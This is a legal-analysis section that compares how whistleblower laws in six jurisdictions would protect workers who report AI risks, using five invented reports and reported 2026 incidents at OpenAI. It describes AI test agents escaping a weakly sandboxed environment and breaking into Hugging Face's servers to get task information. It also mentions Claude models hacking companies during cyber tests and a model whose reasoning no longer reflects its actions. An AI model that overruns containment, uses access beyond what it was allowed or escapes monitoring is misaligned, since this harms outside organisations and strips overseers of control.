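Case statistics can't yet show which test protects more people, so this section compares the tests by applying each one to the same five invented reports. In each report, a worker tells a public authority about a problem before it has harmed anyone.

- Report A (biological weapon): A company's tests show that its new model, once a user gets past the safeguards, gives strong help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Managers have read the results, plan no further safeguards, and will release the model worldwide on Monday. The tester puts the chance of an attack that kills thousands at 2 per cent.
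- Report B (poor containment): A company is testing AI agents, built on an unreleased model, behind weak barriers. An engineer sees a one-in-three chance that the agents will get into other organisations' systems within a month. The engineer expects stolen data and repair bills, not injuries. The company has promised nothing in public about how it contains such tests.
- Report C (weak security): Former contractors can still copy the weights of a model that the company sells worldwide. Managers have known this for two months and done nothing. Nobody has stolen the model yet.
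- Report D (lost monitoring): A company uses a model only internally, to write code and run experiments, and has no plan to release it. Staff used to check on the model by reading its written reasoning, but have found that the reasoning no longer reliably matches what it does. Managers keep using it.
- Report E (dropped promise): A company's published safety framework promises that outside experts will test every major model before release. Managers have told staff to stop arranging these tests. The framework on the website has not changed.

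To isolate the question of scope, this comparison assumes that each law covers the worker and accepts the authority they report to. The Californian worker, for example, is one of SB 53's "covered employees". The company is a large developer under SB 53, and its models are above the computing thresholds in California and the EU. Each worker has good evidence and has taken legal advice, so they can reasonably believe the company is breaking a law where there is a respectable argument that it is. The last column treats S.1792, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as if Congress had passed it.

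| Report | Korea | Japan | EU | UK | California | S.1792 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Biological weapon | Unclear | Unprotected | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| B. Poor containment | Unclear | Unprotected | Unclear | Unclear | Unprotected | Unclear |
| C. Weak security | Unclear | Unprotected | Protected | Protected | Unclear | Protected |
| D. Lost monitoring | Unclear | Unprotected | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
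| E. Dropped promise | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unclear | Protected | Protected | Unclear |

"Protected" means that the worker clearly has the better argument, and "unprotected" means that the worker would probably lose. "Unclear" means that the result depends on an unsettled fact or point of law. These labels are predictions based on the wording of the laws, since no court appears to have ruled on a report like any of the five.

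Most of the Korean column depends on whether the AI Basic Act is in the annex to the whistleblower statute and whether the government can order a company to correct a breach of the Act's safety duty. If both are true, reports A to D all have a reasonable claim to protection, and A has the strongest. If either is false, all four would need to fall under some other listed law.

### The biological weapon

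Report A resembles LawAI's example of what section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code does not cover. SB 53 has since filled that gap, and the danger Report A warns of fits the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

The tester should win even against the company's best remaining argument, that a 2 per cent chance is not a "specific and substantial danger". Hardly any catastrophe of the kind SB 53 describes is probable in advance, so the danger test would cover almost nothing if a court required mass death to be probable. The act itself requires only a "foreseeable and material risk".

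S.1792 has no such definition, so the 2 per cent figure is more open to the *Chambers* argument that the harm is too speculative. The imminent release and the test results still favour the tester. The managers' decision to add no safeguards also meets the bill's requirement of a "failure to appropriately respond". If they had added a filter on Friday that the testers thought was useless, the company could say it had responded, and the mark would change to unclear.

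In the EU, protection depends on the launch date. The AI Act mostly doesn't apply to a model until it reaches the market, but a launch planned for Monday without further safeguards makes a breach of Article 55's duty to mitigate systemic risks "very likely". The case for protecting the same report would have been much weaker six months earlier, with no launch planned, although the company would have had more time to fix the problem.

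The London tester can rely on the same breach of EU law, because section 43B of the Employment Rights Act covers breaches of any country's law. Monday's release is also certain enough to meet the *Kraus* test, under which "likely" means more probable than not. So only a tester who believed the release was lawful would have to persuade a tribunal that a 2 per cent chance of disaster leaves people "likely to be endangered".

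In Japan, the listed law on biological weapons covers making them but not releasing a model that could help someone else make them. The tester therefore has no reportable fact, despite strong evidence of a grave danger.

### A warning before the Hugging Face intrusion

Report B has a real counterpart. In July 2026 a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI is not the only company to have had this problem. Anthropic has reported that some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) note in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

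OpenAI had some warning. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apparently had an internal security incident on 4 July and then restricted what the agents could do, but that the restriction did not fully work and the attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July. Congressman Casar (2026) wrote in a letter to OpenAI on 2 September that its answers to his questions had revealed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices". (A sandbox is an isolated environment for running software safely.) If he is right, an engineer could have noticed the weakness before the agents got out.

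Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current American law would have protected an employee who saw the risk and told the government. For an employee in California, protection would depend on what they expected the agents to do. SB 53's list of causes fits well, since it includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the law's threshold is 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and breaking into one company's servers for information falls far short of that.

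The employee could reply that the risk looked larger beforehand than it turned out to be, because agents that can reach one company's servers may be able to reach a hospital's. This is fair, because whether the law protects a belief depends on what the worker knew when they reported it. But the employee would need evidence about where the agents could go and what they might do there. The engineer in report B expects only stolen data and repair bills, so SB 53's danger test doesn't protect the report.

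Section 1102.5 doesn't help the engineer either, because poor containment does not clearly break any law that the section covers. According to Merken and Scarcella, a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may not have a clear duty to disclose it if there has been no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers.

Under S.1792, protection would depend partly on when the employee reported. Before 4 July, an employee would have had to show both a substantial and specific danger and a poor response to it. From 4 July the danger was easier to prove, but OpenAI had also responded to it. An employee who warned on 6 July that the new restriction would not hold would have been right, but would still have needed reasonable grounds for saying that the company's response was inappropriate. A court could easily regard a quick but imperfect fix as appropriate.

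In Britain, report B has two weaknesses. A one-in-three chance is not "likely" under *Kraus*, and stolen data doesn't obviously endanger anyone's health or safety. The engineer could argue instead that careless containment breaches a legal duty to the owners of the other systems. The employer would answer that only an intrusion would breach that duty, and that an intrusion probably won't happen by the engineer's own estimate. After an episode like the one on 4 July, an engineer might reasonably have put the chance above one half, which would fix the first weakness but not the second.

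The agents in report B ran on an unreleased model, so the company can argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't yet cover it. If the model were already on sale in Europe, Article 55 would apply, and the engineer could argue that the company was failing to mitigate a risk of losing control of its AI. The company could reply that a few break-ins are not a systemic risk.

Japan's list includes the law against unauthorised computer access, but no such access has happened yet and the company is not attempting any. The engineer might have a case if managers expected an intrusion and went ahead anyway, since that would look more like planning a crime than carelessness.

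### After the intrusion

Most of these answers change once the agents have broken in. Hugging Face treated the intrusion as a possible crime. On 16 July it announced that it had caught an attack by an autonomous agent and had told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the cause, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

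An employee who learned on 10 July that the company's agents were inside another firm's servers and told the FBI would be reporting something that had happened. Breaking into computers is a federal crime, but it is less certain that anyone at the company committed it, since computer crimes usually require some kind of guilty knowledge. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. However, Merken and Scarcella explain that prosecutors could argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed its system's misconduct.

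The employee doesn't have to settle that question. Section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation, so the report could be protected even if prosecutors never brought a charge. S.1792 would similarly cover a report of a violation of federal law. In Britain the criminal-offence heading would apply, and under *Babula* the employee could be protected even if wrong about whether the facts amounted to a crime. In Japan the listed law on computer access would be relevant here, although the employee would need reasonable grounds to think that a person had committed an offence.

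The EU directive changes less, because it does not cover ordinary computer crime. The employee would have to show a breach of a listed law on network security or of the AI Act, such as the company's failure to report a serious incident involving a model the Act covers.

An intrusion can also create duties to disclose, and a company that keeps quiet may breach them. Every American state requires companies to notify people when a security breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. SB 53 also sets deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) accuses OpenAI of keeping at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators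 found it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." An employee who reported such a delay would still have to identify a duty that applied to the incident.

So the engineer who warns about weak containment is in a worse legal position than the colleague who reports the break-in, although only the engineer's report could have prevented it. Legislators could correct this without amending any whistleblower law. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add containment provisions to a federal AI bill. Senators are also considering a "duty of care" that would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. If federal law required adequate containment, weak barriers would themselves be a breach, and section 1102.5 would protect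 report B in California from the day that requirement took effect.

### Stealable weights

In Report C, a company that lets former contractors copy the weights is probably already breaching Article 55's cybersecurity duty, even if no one ever steals them. The worker therefore doesn't have to estimate the chance of a theft or predict what a thief would do with the model. The British worker can again rely on the breach of EU law.

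S.1792 also protects report C because it separately covers reports of security lapses, which makes C the safest of the five reports under the bill.

California may not protect this worker, which is surprising given that most of the leading developers are based there. Section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal, state and local law, so the breach of Article 55 doesn't count. Under SB 53's danger test, the worker can point out that the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a company stores a model. But before anyone died, someone would have to steal the weights, remove the safeguards and then use the model in an attack. A court might think that too remote to be a specific danger.

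The Californian worker's better argument depends on the company's own safety framework. If the company promises in the framework to cancel people's access when they leave, its failure to do so violates SB 53, and any employee may report it. If the company says only that it takes security seriously, the worker has to rely on the danger test instead.

Japan's laws on computer access punish the thief, but not the owner who made the theft easy. Data protection law requires businesses to look after personal information, but model weights are not personal information in the ordinary sense. To rely on that law, the worker would need evidence that someone could extract people's private details from this particular model.

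### A model that nobody can check

Report D is difficult under every test because the loss of monitoring also removes the evidence needed to meet a danger test. American courts ask how likely the harm is and how soon it might come, but the worker can only say that if the model began to do something harmful, the staff might not notice.

An employer would call that speculation. The worker's best answer is that losing the means of detecting a danger can itself be dangerous. If an airliner's altimeter fails in cloud, the passengers are in danger even if nobody on board knows whether there is a mountain ahead. The comparison is stronger if the model has access to the company's most sensitive systems, rather than just drafting emails, or if it has misbehaved before. If neither is true, the worker would probably lose under the American formula, and a British tribunal might not accept that anyone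 was "endangered".

California offers a second route, through the regular summaries of internal risks that SB 53 requires. Until the next summary is submitted, the worker can report only the danger. If that summary left out a monitoring failure that made such a risk materially worse, the worker could try to report the omission as a breach.

The EU's test depends on whether the AI Act covers a model that the company never intends to sell, which is unsettled. Koch reports that OpenAI's documentation describes GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor, and that the company released it two days after its chief scientist spoke of wanting "to prevent a race into unmonitorability". Because the model is on sale, OpenAI has to assess and mitigate its systemic risks, and an employee who knew that it had not done so could report a breach. An employee worried about an equally opaque model that stays inside the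 company may have no breach to report, even if that model has far more access to important systems.

Japan's list has no obvious place for report D. Using software you can't fully check is not a crime, and no authority seems able to issue an order about it backed by a penalty.

### The promise and where the company made it

Report E is one of the safest to make in California, although it seems the least serious of the five because it describes no danger. SB 53 makes published frameworks binding, so breaking the promise violates state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it. Quietly editing the document would not have helped the company, since SB 53 also requires it to publish material changes.

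The same promise made elsewhere might have no legal effect. In September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a commitment to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. According to Koch, President Trump called the accord "morally binding". An employee who reported only that a company had broken this moral commitment would not be protected under any of the six tests.

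British law makes a similar distinction. It protects the London worker because they took advice and know that SB 53 made the promise legally binding. A colleague who saw only a broken promise would have a weaker claim, like the sales executive in *Eiger*.

S.1792 does not cover breaches of state law, so the worker could not rely on SB 53. The worker would need to report a federal violation, and the most promising is deception. Merken and Scarcella explain that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company whose claims about its safeguards prove inaccurate. A company whose website promises outside tests that no longer take place fits that description. The company could argue that a safety framework few customers have read does not affect their choice of chatbot.

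In the EU, much depends on what replaced the outside tests, because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation. If the company's own staff now test its models just as thoroughly, it has broken its promise but perhaps not the law. If nobody tests them, the worker has a breach to report. In Korea and Japan, abandoning a voluntary promise carries no sanction, so the worker would have to make a different report, showing that the outdated document misled consumers in a way that a listed law punishes.

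### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

A worker can raise a concern that is clearly within scope and still lose their case, because the employer may have had another reason for dismissing them or the law may not count what they did as a report. A dispute at OpenAI raises both problems.

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

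OpenAI says the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, and called it a significant breach of trust. In an internal memo, the company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." It has not said publicly what information it says they mishandled or which policies it says they broke.

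The researchers deny wrongdoing. In an open letter of 8 October they rejected the suggestion that they had leaked information to the press, and said they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also gave a separate account of the reason OpenAI had offered:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
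- Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and she told the executive about her mistake within minutes.

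No outside reviewer had checked either account by 11 October, when Bot Mutiny published *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Press reports from that fortnight describe letters and social media posts but no lawsuit or official complaint, though one may have been filed later.

None of the six tests could determine why OpenAI acted. Even if one of the three had made report B to a government office in a country where the law clearly protected it, OpenAI could still say it had dismissed the person over an email or a document. A court would then have to look at the timing, the company's records and how it had treated other staff who did the same thing. Bot Mutiny, citing CNBC, notes that all three had publicly called for caution or raised safety concerns in September. That is consistent with retaliation, but people who work on safety would be expected to do this anyway, so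 it proves little by itself.

Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier dismissal that presents the same difficulty. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Widening the scope of the law would not help a court decide whom to believe, but rules on the burden of proof might. The EU, for example, presumes that a detriment following a report is retaliation.

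The other problem is whether talking to METR was a report at all. An employee who answers an auditor's questions may just be doing assigned work. If so, the employer has no good reason to complain, but the employee may not have made a protected disclosure. METR is not a public authority, and an employee can give it technical details without alleging a breach or a danger. If the conversation went beyond the assigned work, the employer has a stronger complaint and the employee has a greater need for legal protection.

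It may be hard to say where the assigned work ended. In their letter, the researchers describe the incident and its investigation as unprecedented, and recall that internal policies "were being developed in real time". A company and its staff could honestly disagree about what such policies allowed on a given day.

Section 1102.5 deals with part of this problem by protecting a qualifying disclosure even if making it is one of the employee's duties. But it covers only reports to government bodies and certain people within the company, and an outside auditor may be neither. Britain's Employment Rights Act is more helpful because it treats a worker's qualifying disclosure to an outsider as a disclosure to the employer if the worker makes it under a procedure that the employer has authorised. A tribunal would therefore have to decide what the employer had authorised the worker to tell the auditor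 before deciding whether the law protected the conversation.
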